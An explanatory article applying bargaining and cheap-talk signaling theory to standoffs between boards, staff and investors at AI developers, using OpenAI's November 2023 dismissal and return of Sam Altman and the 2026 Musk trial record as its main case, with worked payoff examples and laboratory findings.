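# Cheap talk, bluffs and costly signals in standoffs between AI boards, staff and investors

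## The parties to a standoff at an AI developer and what each can threaten

Companies that develop advanced AI depend on investors and scarce staff. A few of these companies have also placed a board or a trust above the investors to put safety or the public benefit ahead of profit. When these groups fall out, they use threats as well as legal rights. Staff threaten to resign, investors threaten to withhold money, and a board threatens to dismiss the chief executive. Bargaining theory and signaling theory offer ways to tell which threats to believe. Both are part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The best documented case is the November 2023 standoff at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in which the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days.

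### Who controls what, and who can withhold what

An oversight body is a board, trust, committee or public authority with the formal right to overrule a developer's managers or investors. Strong versions are rare. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) know of only three firms that took investors' money and then let self-appointed guardians override those investors for the sake of a sharply conflicting mission: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. An oversight body's power is formal control, meaning rights in law or contract, such as the right to dismiss a chief executive. It can refuse its consent, but it seldom has money, computers or labor of its own to withhold.

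The board can revoke a chief executive's authority, so the chief executive's formal position in a dispute with the board is weak. The chief executive may still have great leverage, which is the ability to hurt the other side by leaving, suing or withholding something it needs, whatever the contracts say. A chief executive who brought in the investors and hired the senior staff may be able to take both along when leaving.

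Staff have almost no formal control, but they can withhold work that few other people can do. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls employees and suppliers with large equity stakes "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, but researchers can cripple the company by walking out, whereas it keeps running when a shareholder sells.

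Investors in an ordinary company elect the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic both limited that right, which leaves their investors with the threats of withholding the next round of funding and suing. A lawsuit is a weak threat against a nonprofit, because usually only the directors and the state attorney general have standing to enforce the directors' duties. An investor that is also a supplier can also threaten to stop supplying the company. Microsoft provided OpenAI's computing power, and according to *Amoral Drift*, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

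Rival employers can make offers to the staff, and a good offer changes what the staff can plausibly threaten. They have no formal role and can't take anything away from the board. In November 2023 Microsoft was an investor, a supplier and a would-be employer at once, which is one reason the episode is hard to interpret.

### Threats, bluffs and backward reasoning

A threat is a statement that the speaker will harm the listener unless the listener meets a demand. Carrying it out usually hurts the speaker too. An engineer who resigns, for example, loses a salary and perhaps unvested shares. Whether to believe a threat therefore depends on what the speaker would want to do after the listener refuses, when the harm can no longer win the demand. The threat is credible if the speaker would still prefer to carry it out, and a bluff otherwise.

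Game theorists analyze standoffs using payoffs, which are numbers for how much a party values each possible outcome, counting money, reputation and conscience. An especially important payoff here is the outside option, which is what a party gets if it leaves the negotiation for good.

Suppose that the staff of a developer demand that the board reverse a decision, and say that they will leave otherwise. The board moves first and either grants the demand or refuses it. If it refuses, the staff move second and either stay or leave. The payoffs, invented for the example, are these:

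| Outcome | Board's payoff | Staff's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The board grants the demand | 6 | 10 |
| The board refuses and the staff stay | 10 | 5 |
| The board refuses and the staff leave | 0 | 2 |

The staff's threat to walk out fails if the board reasons backward from the last move. Once the board has refused, the staff get 5 for staying and 2 for leaving, so they stay. The board can foresee this, so it expects 6 from granting the demand and 10 from refusing, and it refuses. A board that considered only how disastrous a walkout would be would give in.

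An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own plan. One equilibrium of this game is "refuse" together with "stay if refused". Another is "grant" together with "leave if refused". A board that expects a walkout does best to grant the demand, and the staff then never have to carry out their threat. A bluff can therefore succeed as long as nobody tests it. Backward reasoning rules out the second equilibrium because the staff would not leave if the board actually refused. Game theorists call an equilibrium that passes this test subgame perfect.

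Suppose another company now offers the staff good jobs, so that leaving is worth 7 to them instead of 2. They would then leave if the board refused their demand. The board would get 6 from granting it and 0 from refusing, so it grants it. The staff's outside option is the only thing that has changed, since the board's legal rights and the damage a walkout would do are the same as before.

Even a credible threat can fail. Fried and Reiter repeat a press account that during the OpenAI standoff, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty, and one of them answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. If that director meant it, the 0 in the table is wrong. A board that values a mass departure at 7 will refuse and the staff will leave, with both sides acting sensibly given what they value.

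The example also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs in the table. A real board does not know whether leaving is worth 2 or 7 to its staff, and staff who want their way have an incentive to say 7.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit to raise capital, explaining that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and in attracting talented people (OpenAI, 2019). The company could pay investors and employees a return only up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was a hundred times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes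 in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

It is doubtful that the cap restrained anyone much. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in an internal email in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and was not "terribly constraining". GeekWire found the email among the court documents described below. The limits on investors' control were stronger. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation gave the directors alone the right to elect and remove one another, and Fried and Reiter find no fiduciary duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors.

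OpenAI's board had six directors on the morning of 17 November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) stated in its announcement of Altman's dismissal that the independent directors held no equity in the company. A threat to the company's value was therefore not a threat to their own money.

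Microsoft had by then committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the operating company, but it had no seat on the board and, as its executive Michael Wetter later testified, "zero voting rights". According to GeekWire's documents, however, certain "Major Decisions" under the 2019 agreement needed approval from partners who had put in a majority of the invested money, and Microsoft had put in 85% of it. This in effect gave Microsoft a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. An internal OpenAI memo gives these examples but does not include the choice of a chief executive, so Microsoft had no comparable right to stop the board from dismissing Altman.

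The staff, about 770 people, received much of their pay as equity in OpenAI, whose shares had no public market. They could sell it mainly through tender offers, in which outside investors buy shares from employees. One such sale, to the investment firm Thrive Capital, closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. *Amoral Drift* reports that after the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of employee share sales and considering whether to mark OpenAI's equity down to zero. The board's decision had thus lowered the staff's payoff from staying before any rival employer raised their payoff from leaving.

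OpenAI changed this structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company beneath it and can replace them at any time. The foundation owns 26% of that company, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and no shareholder's returns are capped.

### From dismissal to return, 17 to 22 November 2023

Fried and Reiter reconstruct the standoff from press reports, and GeekWire adds, from the court documents, what passed between Microsoft and Altman.

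- Friday, 17 November: At noon in San Francisco the board told Altman on a video call that it was dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Murati had warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of researchers. Many other employees told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.
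- Saturday, 18 November: Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return. In the evening Microsoft told Altman that it had a new subsidiary ready to support him.
- Sunday, 19 November: The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and the four remaining directors wrote to staff that they stood by the dismissal. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft.
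- Monday, 20 November: Some 700 employees signed a letter saying that they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it. So did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal as a director and now said publicly that he regretted it.
- Tuesday, 21 November: Altman and Microsoft's executives went through candidates for a new board by text message, while Shear talked to the remaining directors. At some point in his two days as interim chief executive, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.
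- Wednesday, 22 November: The board gave way. Altman came back as chief executive, though not yet as a director, and every director except D'Angelo left. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on the new board. GeekWire, which gives its times in Pacific time, puts the announcement late on the 21st.

The directors held the same formal control on the Tuesday as on the Friday, since no court had ruled against them and no investor had outvoted them. *Amoral Drift* suggests that they misjudged the power of staff and of Microsoft because they were too far from the company's daily work to sense it, but admits that this is speculation. Fried and Reiter see the control itself as the problem. They argue that directors who answer to nobody and have no incentive tied to the mission may endanger the investors and then defeat their own purpose, as these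 directors did when Altman stayed and several safety-minded researchers later left. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the parties privately expected of each other at the time. Outsiders can rarely learn that about a boardroom dispute, but in this case a lawsuit has made some of it public.

### What the lawsuit made public

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave it $38 million in its first years and now owns a competing AI developer, sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. He accused them of abandoning the nonprofit mission and accused Microsoft of helping them. To prepare for trial, each side could demand the other's internal documents and question witnesses under oath in depositions. Much of this material became public in 2025 and 2026. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents before the trial, including emails, slide decks, deposition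 transcripts and the text messages between Nadella and Altman. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The witnesses included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Taylor, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal. According to Fortune (2026), the jury ruled only on the three-year time limit, not on the merits. It did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust. It also did not consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself tried to hire away its employees for a rival business,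 according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore doesn't establish who bluffed in November 2023 or whether the board was right.

The record is useful for studying threats mainly because it shows how public and private statements differed. On the day of the dismissal, Fried and Reiter recount, Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its commitment to its partnership with OpenAI, to Murati and to the team. By the following evening, according to the text messages, its lawyers had prepared the paperwork for a company that Altman could join. Anyone relying only on the public statement would have misjudged what Microsoft was prepared to do.

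But litigants chose the exhibits, and GeekWire cautions that the documents it read are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. Since Musk had accused Microsoft of aiding the alleged breach, his lawyers had good reason to favor messages that make Microsoft look powerful over any that make it look helpless. The public copies also black out the names of the candidates whom Nadella and his colleagues turned down for the new board. The dated text messages are strong evidence of what was written and when. Little can be inferred from the absence of a message, particularly about the directors who carried out the dismissal, because Musk's lawyers had less reason to disclose their deliberations.

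Testimony needs a different kind of caution because the witnesses, though under oath, spoke long after the events and knew how the standoff had ended. Several also had reputations to defend. Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's honesty, and Altman's lawyers had the same incentive to attack Musk's. Private messages from the time were written without hindsight, but they could still be strategic. For example, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote on the Saturday evening that the company was "ready to go", his words reached Altman, who could use them in his ongoing negotiations with the board.

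## When words alone carry information

The board in the earlier example could not find out what leaving was worth to its staff just by asking them, because their answer would be cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, that commits nobody to anything and that cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still change what a sensible listener believes, depending on whether speakers who know different things also want the listener to believe different things.

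### Why "we will quit" can tell a board nothing

Suppose that the staff may be of two types. Leavers have an outside option worth 7 and would go if the board refused their demand. Stayers have an outside option worth 2 and would remain. The other payoffs are the same as before:

| Type of staff | Staff's payoff if the board grants | Staff's payoff if the board refuses | Board's payoff if it grants | Board's payoff if it refuses |
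|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Stayers | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The board would like to give in to leavers and refuse stayers. Suppose it grants the demand if the staff say "we will quit" and refuses otherwise. Leavers then gain 3 by saying it, and stayers, who are bluffing, gain 5. Both types say it, so the board learns nothing from hearing it.

The board must then rely on what it believed beforehand. If it thinks the chance of facing leavers is p, refusing is worth 10(1 − p) on average and granting is worth 6, so it should grant the demand only if p is above 0.4. A board that put the chance at 30% before the threat still puts it at 30% afterwards, so it refuses.

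Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The speaker's words are unrelated to the facts, the listener ignores them, and neither could do better by changing only their own behavior. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that every cheap talk situation has such an equilibrium, since a speaker nobody listens to may as well say anything. Often there are better equilibria too, but not here, because both types want to send whichever message is most likely to win a concession.

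Farrell and Rabin also give two tests for statements about the speaker's intentions. A statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. The threat "We will quit" fails both tests when employees make it to a board. Employees who would stay want the board to believe it as much as those who would leave, and leaving is no more attractive if the board believes the threat but still refuses. The same words can be self-committing when employees say them to one another, if each would rather leave with colleagues than stay without them.

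### Talk between parties whose interests partly agree

Farrell and Rabin's simplest example of useful talk is a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability and could easily lie about it. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her without seeing a certificate. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing when she says she is able, because she would say so either way.

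Most advice to a board falls between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of such cases, usually called the Crawford-Sobel model. In a boardroom version, the head of research knows how much damage a decision will do to the company, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the board thinks every value equally likely. The head of research reports to the board, which then chooses the size of its concession. If the damage is s and the concession is y, the board's loss is (y − s)², so it wants a concession exactly equal to the damage. The head of research's loss is (y − s − b)², where b is the bias, or how much more the head of research wants the board to concede than the board itself wants to.

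The board cannot believe an exact report from the head of research, who wants it to overestimate the true figure by b. If the board took the report at face value, the head of research would add b to the true figure, and if the board subtracted b to correct for this, the head of research would add 2b. Vague reports can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the speaker in effect reveals only which of several intervals the true value lies in.

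The lengths of these intervals follow from the condition that a speaker who knows the damage is exactly at a cut point must be indifferent between the reports on either side. A board that knows only which interval the damage falls in does best to concede the midpoint of that interval. If a cut point c has an interval of length L below it and one of length M above it, the two reports lead to concessions of c − L/2 and c + M/2. For the speaker to be indifferent, their ideal concession, c + b, must lie halfway between these two. This gives M = L + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

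If there are N intervals and the shortest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. L can be positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, so the largest whole number N that meets this condition is the largest number of messages the board can usefully tell apart.

With a bias of 0.1, the expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so at most two messages are possible. The cut is at 0.3, which gives intervals of length 0.3 and 0.7. The board concedes 0.15 when it hears "minor damage" and 0.65 when it hears "serious damage". A head of research who knows that the damage is 0.2 would like a concession of 0.3. Saying "minor damage" gets a concession that is 0.15 too low, and saying "serious damage" gets one that is 0.35 too high, so honesty is better even for a speaker who would like to exaggerate a little.

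| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cut points | Board's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

When the bias is 0.25 or more, there is only babbling, and the board loses as much as if nobody had spoken. Alarming reports are also the least precise. At a bias of 0.2, "serious" covers everything from 0.1 to 1, so the board learns little more than that the damage is not trivial. Even a biased adviser does better when believed. With a bias of 0.1, the head of research's average loss is 0.041 if the board relies on the two messages and 0.093 if it ignores them.

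A board can therefore learn something from a warning by an executive who shares most of its aims, and it should ask how far that executive's preferred decision differs from its own. Talk alone does not inform the board when it comes from employees who want a dismissal reversed however little damage it does. These employees want the board to believe whatever damage estimate will make it give in, rather than one that is too high by a fixed amount.

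### Talk before bargaining

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, modeled a buyer and a seller who may talk before they each name a price. A party that says it is keen can expect worse terms, and would have no reason to say so if that didn't also make the bargaining more likely to continue. Someone with a lot to gain from a deal may accept that tradeoff, while someone with little to gain prefers to look reluctant and risk losing the deal. The two types then say different things, so their words carry information.

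In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) found field evidence of such an exchange in millions of online bargains. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. The researchers argue that some sellers use round prices to show that they would accept less for a quick sale. Any seller can type a round number, but the lower price keeps patient sellers from copying impatient ones.

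In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) prove that when a seller sets the price of a single good, prior talk makes neither side better off, because every buyer would send whichever message brings the lowest price. Talk can help when something besides price matters. In one of their examples, a dealer has one car, which cost $30, and buyers don't yet know its color. Half the buyers will pay $40 for their favorite color and nothing for the other. The rest will pay $48 for their favorite and $46 for the other. If buyers stay silent, the dealer charges $46 and earns $8 on average, while buyers gain an average of 50 cents. If buyers first name their favorite color, the dealer cuts the price to $40 when the car matches. The dealer's average profit rises to $9 and the buyers' average gain to $2. Buyers gain nothing by lying about their favorite because they don't yet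 know the car's color.

A standoff over one yes-or-no demand, such as reinstating a chief executive, resembles the case of a single good. If the parties are also arguing over who sits on the board and whether to hold an investigation, the staff could say which issue matters most to them. The board would have some reason to listen, because putting one demand first means pressing less hard on the others. The comparison is loose, since a board does not post prices, but it suggests that directors will learn more by asking staff to rank their demands than by asking whether they are serious.

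### One post, several audiences

An employee who publicly threatens to resign is addressing the board, colleagues and rival employers at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how one listener's presence changes what another can believe. The model has two possible states of the world, such as "I would leave" and "I would stay", and two listeners whose best actions depend on which is true. For each listener and state, it compares the speaker's payoff when the listener acts on the truth with the payoff when the listener acts on the opposite belief.

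In a private conversation, honest talk is possible only if this gain is not negative in either state. A speaker who addresses everyone at once has to send them all the same message, so the gains across audiences are added together, and only the total in each state must not be negative. The table applies this to the threatening post. The board's row uses the payoffs given earlier, where a leaver gains 3 if the board knows the truth and a stayer loses 5. The other numbers and the third audience are invented, and the third audience's gains are added in the same way.

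| Listener | Speaker's gain from the truth if a leaver | Speaker's gain from the truth if a stayer |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 3 | −5 |
| Colleagues | 1 | 6 |
| Rival employers | 2 | −2 |
| All three | 6 | −1 |

When colleagues think someone is leaving, they hand that person's projects to others, which doesn't harm a leaver but harms a stayer a lot. This harm comes from how people react to the post, not from posting it, so the post is still cheap talk. If only the board and colleagues read it, the totals are 4 and 1. Stayers then have no reason to pretend, so the board can believe a public claim that it could not have believed if made privately. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

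Rival employers spoil this by making offers to people who seem ready to leave, which a stayer can use to ask for a raise. The stayer's total falls to −1, so stayers post the threat as well and nobody learns anything from it, including colleagues who could have learned the truth in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They also describe mutual discipline, in which a speaker would tell each listener an opposite lie in private. For example, a company wants bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor, so it may tell the truth when both are listening.

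A board should therefore not believe a threat merely because it is public. It should ask whether anyone who reads the threat would punish a bluffer. If most of the company supports the threat, colleagues may instead shun anyone who admits they would stay. The 6 in the table then becomes negative, and the board learns even less from the public post than before.

Goltsman and Pavlov's *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (2008) extended the Crawford-Sobel model to more than one listener. It found that a speaker who can inform both listeners in private can always inform them in public, and that public messages sometimes work when private ones fail. Combining public and private messages can convey more than either alone. Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory test, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second listener changes communication between the speaker and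 the first.

### What people do with threats in the laboratory

These models assume that speakers lie whenever it benefits them and that listeners know it. Experiments show that people give threats more weight than the models predict. Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003), in *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Both players had private information and could lie about it, and the lies could be discovered later. Lies and threats that players had no good reason to believe changed both the offers and the responses. Responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers, and they also rejected low offers more often. Players who lied did better in the short run, but their partners punished them later.

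Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, tested threats in a setting closer to a board facing one challenge after another. Sixteen students played defenders and 16 played entrants. Each defender met eight entrants in turn, and each entrant chose whether to challenge. One defender in three was "strong" and earned more by fighting a challenge than by conceding. The others were "weak" and earned 160 points by conceding but only 70 by fighting. Entrants did not know which type they faced, but they could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers. After five rounds of the whole game without messages, the experimenters let defenders send each entrant a private message promising to fight or not to fight.

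Weak and strong defenders both want to scare entrants off, so theory predicts that all of them will threaten and that entrants will ignore the threats. Defenders did threaten 91% of the time, but in the first period only 38% of entrants challenged after a threat, compared with 83% in the silent game. The effect was gone after the second period, once entrants could judge defenders by their record. Weak defenders were also about 16 percentage points more likely to fight in the first period when they could send messages, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat may show that the defender understands the game, or that some people dislike breaking their word. All the students played the silent version first, so practice could explain part of the change. Entrants' behavior shifted very little over the silent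 rounds, but defenders' behavior changed significantly between the first and second, so Tingley and Walter left the first round of each version out of their comparison of defenders.

A larger experiment gives a better idea of how often people carry out threats. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), in *Threats*, paired up 294 strangers to divide $20. The first mover could share the money or grab most of it. After a grab, the second mover could accept the remainder or destroy the whole sum. In half the sessions, the second mover could send a message beforehand, and just over half of these messages were threats. In the simpler version of the game, 66% of first movers shared after a threat, against 46% after other messages. When the first mover grabbed, second movers who had made a threat destroyed the money 43% of the time, against 18% for those who had sent other messages.

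The threats were therefore informative, though more than half of those that failed to deter were bluffs. They may have mainly separated people who would punish from people who wouldn't, since the overall rate of punishment after a grab was 30% with or without messages. Dufwenberg and colleagues offer another explanation, that making a threat raises the speaker's hopes, so disappointment makes them angrier. In support of this, participants' stated plans to punish rose by about six points when they could send messages. If they are right, making a threat can make it more credible, and a board that dismisses it as a bluff may provoke the threatened action.

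These percentages are not forecasts of what boards or staff will do. Dufwenberg and colleagues' participants took home $23.68 on average, and even small costs sharply reduced their willingness to punish. Around half or more of the second movers destroyed the money when doing so cost them $1, but a fifth or fewer did when it cost $5. An engineer who resigns may give up shares worth a large multiple of a year's salary, so anger alone is less likely to make them go through with it. The subjects in these games were also mostly anonymous strangers, whereas directors and senior staff know one another's records and have lawyers to advise them. Empty threats worked best on people who had no record to go by, and this may be the laboratory result most relevant to a boardroom, because a board facing its first walkout is in the same position.

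### The board's statement about Altman

Boards engage in cheap talk too. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they had to persuade staff and investors that they had good grounds, and they relied mainly on a short public announcement. OpenAI said the decision followed a "deliberative review process", which had concluded that Altman was not consistently candid and that this hindered the board in its responsibilities. The directors described no incident and published no evidence. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that a spokesperson did not immediately respond when asked what the lack of candor was about.

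A board with strong grounds would have written such a sentence, but so would a board that had merely lost a power struggle with its chief executive and wanted him gone. Suppose an employee thought there was a 50% chance that the grounds were strong, and that 95% of boards with strong grounds and 90% of boards with weak ones would publish an accusation this vague. Reading it should raise the employee's estimate only to 51%. Now suppose 60% of boards with strong grounds, but only 10% of the others, would describe an incident that staff could check. Publishing one would raise the estimate from 50% to 86%, and failing to publish one would lower it to 31%. These figures are invented, but they show how a board that is telling the truth can lose credibility by being vague, because staff can count the lack of a checkable incident as evidence against it.

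The announcement carried some risk, because a public accusation of dishonesty can bring a lawsuit. The dismissal itself also put the company at risk, which made it a costly signal. But a vaguer accusation is harder to disprove and exposes its author to less risk.

Testimony at the 2026 trial suggests that the directors had more to tell. In a deposition played to the jury, McCauley described "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), and said that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. The directors could have cited examples, even if the pattern was hard to put into one sentence. Staff could have checked, for instance, whether the board had known of ChatGPT before its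 release. The directors may have kept silent because of legal risk, or to protect the executives who had complained to them, but outsiders could not tell whether they had such reasons or simply lacked evidence.

Microsoft did ask for details. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella first wanted to know whether fraud, a security risk or an ethical violation lay behind the dismissal. He testified that the wording about candor "just didn't sort of suffice" and that he had wanted to know the incidents behind it, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. He wasn't told, and suspected jealousy or miscommunication. California Insider adds that board members cited a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety protocols, which would be a stronger charge than the published one but still lacks proof. Nadella's account should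 be treated with some caution, because Musk was accusing Microsoft of aiding OpenAI's alleged breach and it helped the company to have been uninformed. However, the published announcement does lack the detail he said was missing.

Telling Nadella more in private would have helped only if he could verify some of it. The directors wanted Microsoft to stay calm whether or not they had good grounds for removing Altman, so their word alone gave him little information, even in private. Their later conduct may have made their word even less credible. The Daily Journal reports that Altman testified he doubted candor was the full reason for his removal and added that "they asked me to come back the next morning". If that is accurate, the board was reconsidering within a day of announcing that it had lost confidence in him.

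Staff meanwhile heard a competing story. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". This was also cheap talk, since the two men would have wanted staff to believe it whether or not it was true. Employees who discounted both stories were left with their own interests and their existing opinion of Altman, whom they knew far better than they knew the outside directors. Evidence might have changed their opinion of the dismissal without changing what they did. An employee who believed the board entirely could still have wanted Altman back, because the dismissal had put the value of the employee's shares in doubt.

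## Acts that cost something: resignations, forfeited pay and public commitments

A board can more easily dismiss a threat to resign as a bluff than a resignation, because most bluffers would lose too much by leaving. Resigning is a costly signal, meaning an act that requires a greater sacrifice from someone who is bluffing than from someone who is not. The board may learn nothing from an act that requires the same sacrifice from everyone, however painful it is.

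### When an act proves sincerity

Suppose that leaving the company means a loss of 1 for a committed person and 10 for a bluffer, perhaps because the committed person is already unhappy there, whereas the bluffer likes the job and only wants a concession. If V is the value of being believed, each person gains by leaving only when V is greater than their loss. When V is between 1 and 10, only committed people leave, so leaving proves sincerity. Below 1 nobody leaves, and above 10 both types leave, so observers can no longer tell them apart.

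Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, derived a condition of this kind for education. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and employers cannot tell them apart when hiring. Education does not make anyone more productive, but y units cost the first group y and the second group only y/2. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least y* units produces 2 and everyone else produces 1, and pay them accordingly. The less productive workers go without education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, and the more productive ones get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Employers then find their belief confirmed, since everyone they pay 2 produces 2.

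Any y* in that range works equally well, so employers learn no more from a requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, though the higher one costs productive workers more. Signaling can even leave everyone worse off. If 30% of workers are in the less productive group and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average, 1.7. With y* at 1.2, the productive workers keep 1.4 after paying for their education and the others get 1. A board that listens only to people who resign may be similarly wasteful if it could have learned as much from an act that required less sacrifice.

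In the earlier example of a board facing a demand from its staff, being believed was worth 3 to leavers, who would go if the board refused, and 5 to stayers, who would not. An act can separate leavers from stayers only if it costs leavers less than 3 and stayers more than 5. If it cost both groups 4, leavers would not do it, and stayers would if it made the board believe them. An act that costs everyone the same can work only where the sincere have more to gain. For example, a researcher who thinks a product is dangerous may value a delay at 8, while a colleague who only wants to embarrass a manager values it at 3. If demanding the delay meant giving up a bonus worth 5, only the worried researcher would do it.

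Spence pointed out that the same characteristic can be informative for one kind of job and not for another, because the difficulty of acquiring it has to vary with the ability the employer cares about. Leaving is easier for people with strong convictions, but also for people with large savings or a better offer. A resignation therefore shows that someone was willing to leave, but the board needs other evidence to find out why. Public criticism of the company is some evidence of conviction, since someone leaving for better pay has little reason to make enemies.

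### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways a government can back up a threat. A sunk cost signal, such as mobilizing troops, imposes its cost immediately, whatever happens later. A tied hands signal, such as a public vow that voters would punish the government for breaking, is costly only if the government later backs down. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two more. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens. Reducible costs are incurred in advance, but the signaler recovers them by carrying out the threat. Quek's example is someone who packs their bags before threatening to move out.

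The table shows how a signal costing 4 affects stayers, whose threat to leave began as a bluff. It does not distinguish between paying now and paying later.

| Signal | Stayers' payoff if the board grants | If it refuses and they stay | If it refuses and they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Sunk or installment cost | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| Tied hands | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Reducible cost | 6 | 1 | 2 |

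The sunk cost lowers both payoffs after a refusal by 4, so the stayers still prefer to stay. It can convince the board only by showing what kind of person would accept that loss. Tying their hands lowers only the payoff from staying, so they now prefer to leave and the bluff becomes a credible threat. Any penalty above 3 has this effect. A board that would get 6 from granting the demand and 0 from a walkout then grants it, and the staff never incur the penalty.

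But if the board values a departure at 7 instead of 0, it refuses anyway, and the staff leave with a payoff of 2. If they had not tied their hands, they would have stayed and received 5, and the board would have received 10. Fearon's model has a similar tradeoff, in which leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs but run a greater risk of war. In equilibrium they never bluff with either signal. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

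One explanation may be that real acts mix the two mechanisms. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) models mobilization as something a state pays for whether or not it fights, and that improves its chance of winning if it does. Bluffing is possible in equilibrium in this model. Similarly, an executive who sets up a rival company spends money and also makes leaving more attractive. The board should take such preparations seriously, but they do not prove that the executive will leave.

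### How people read costs in experiments

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, with the cost of the signal set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Signal | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
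|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installments | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
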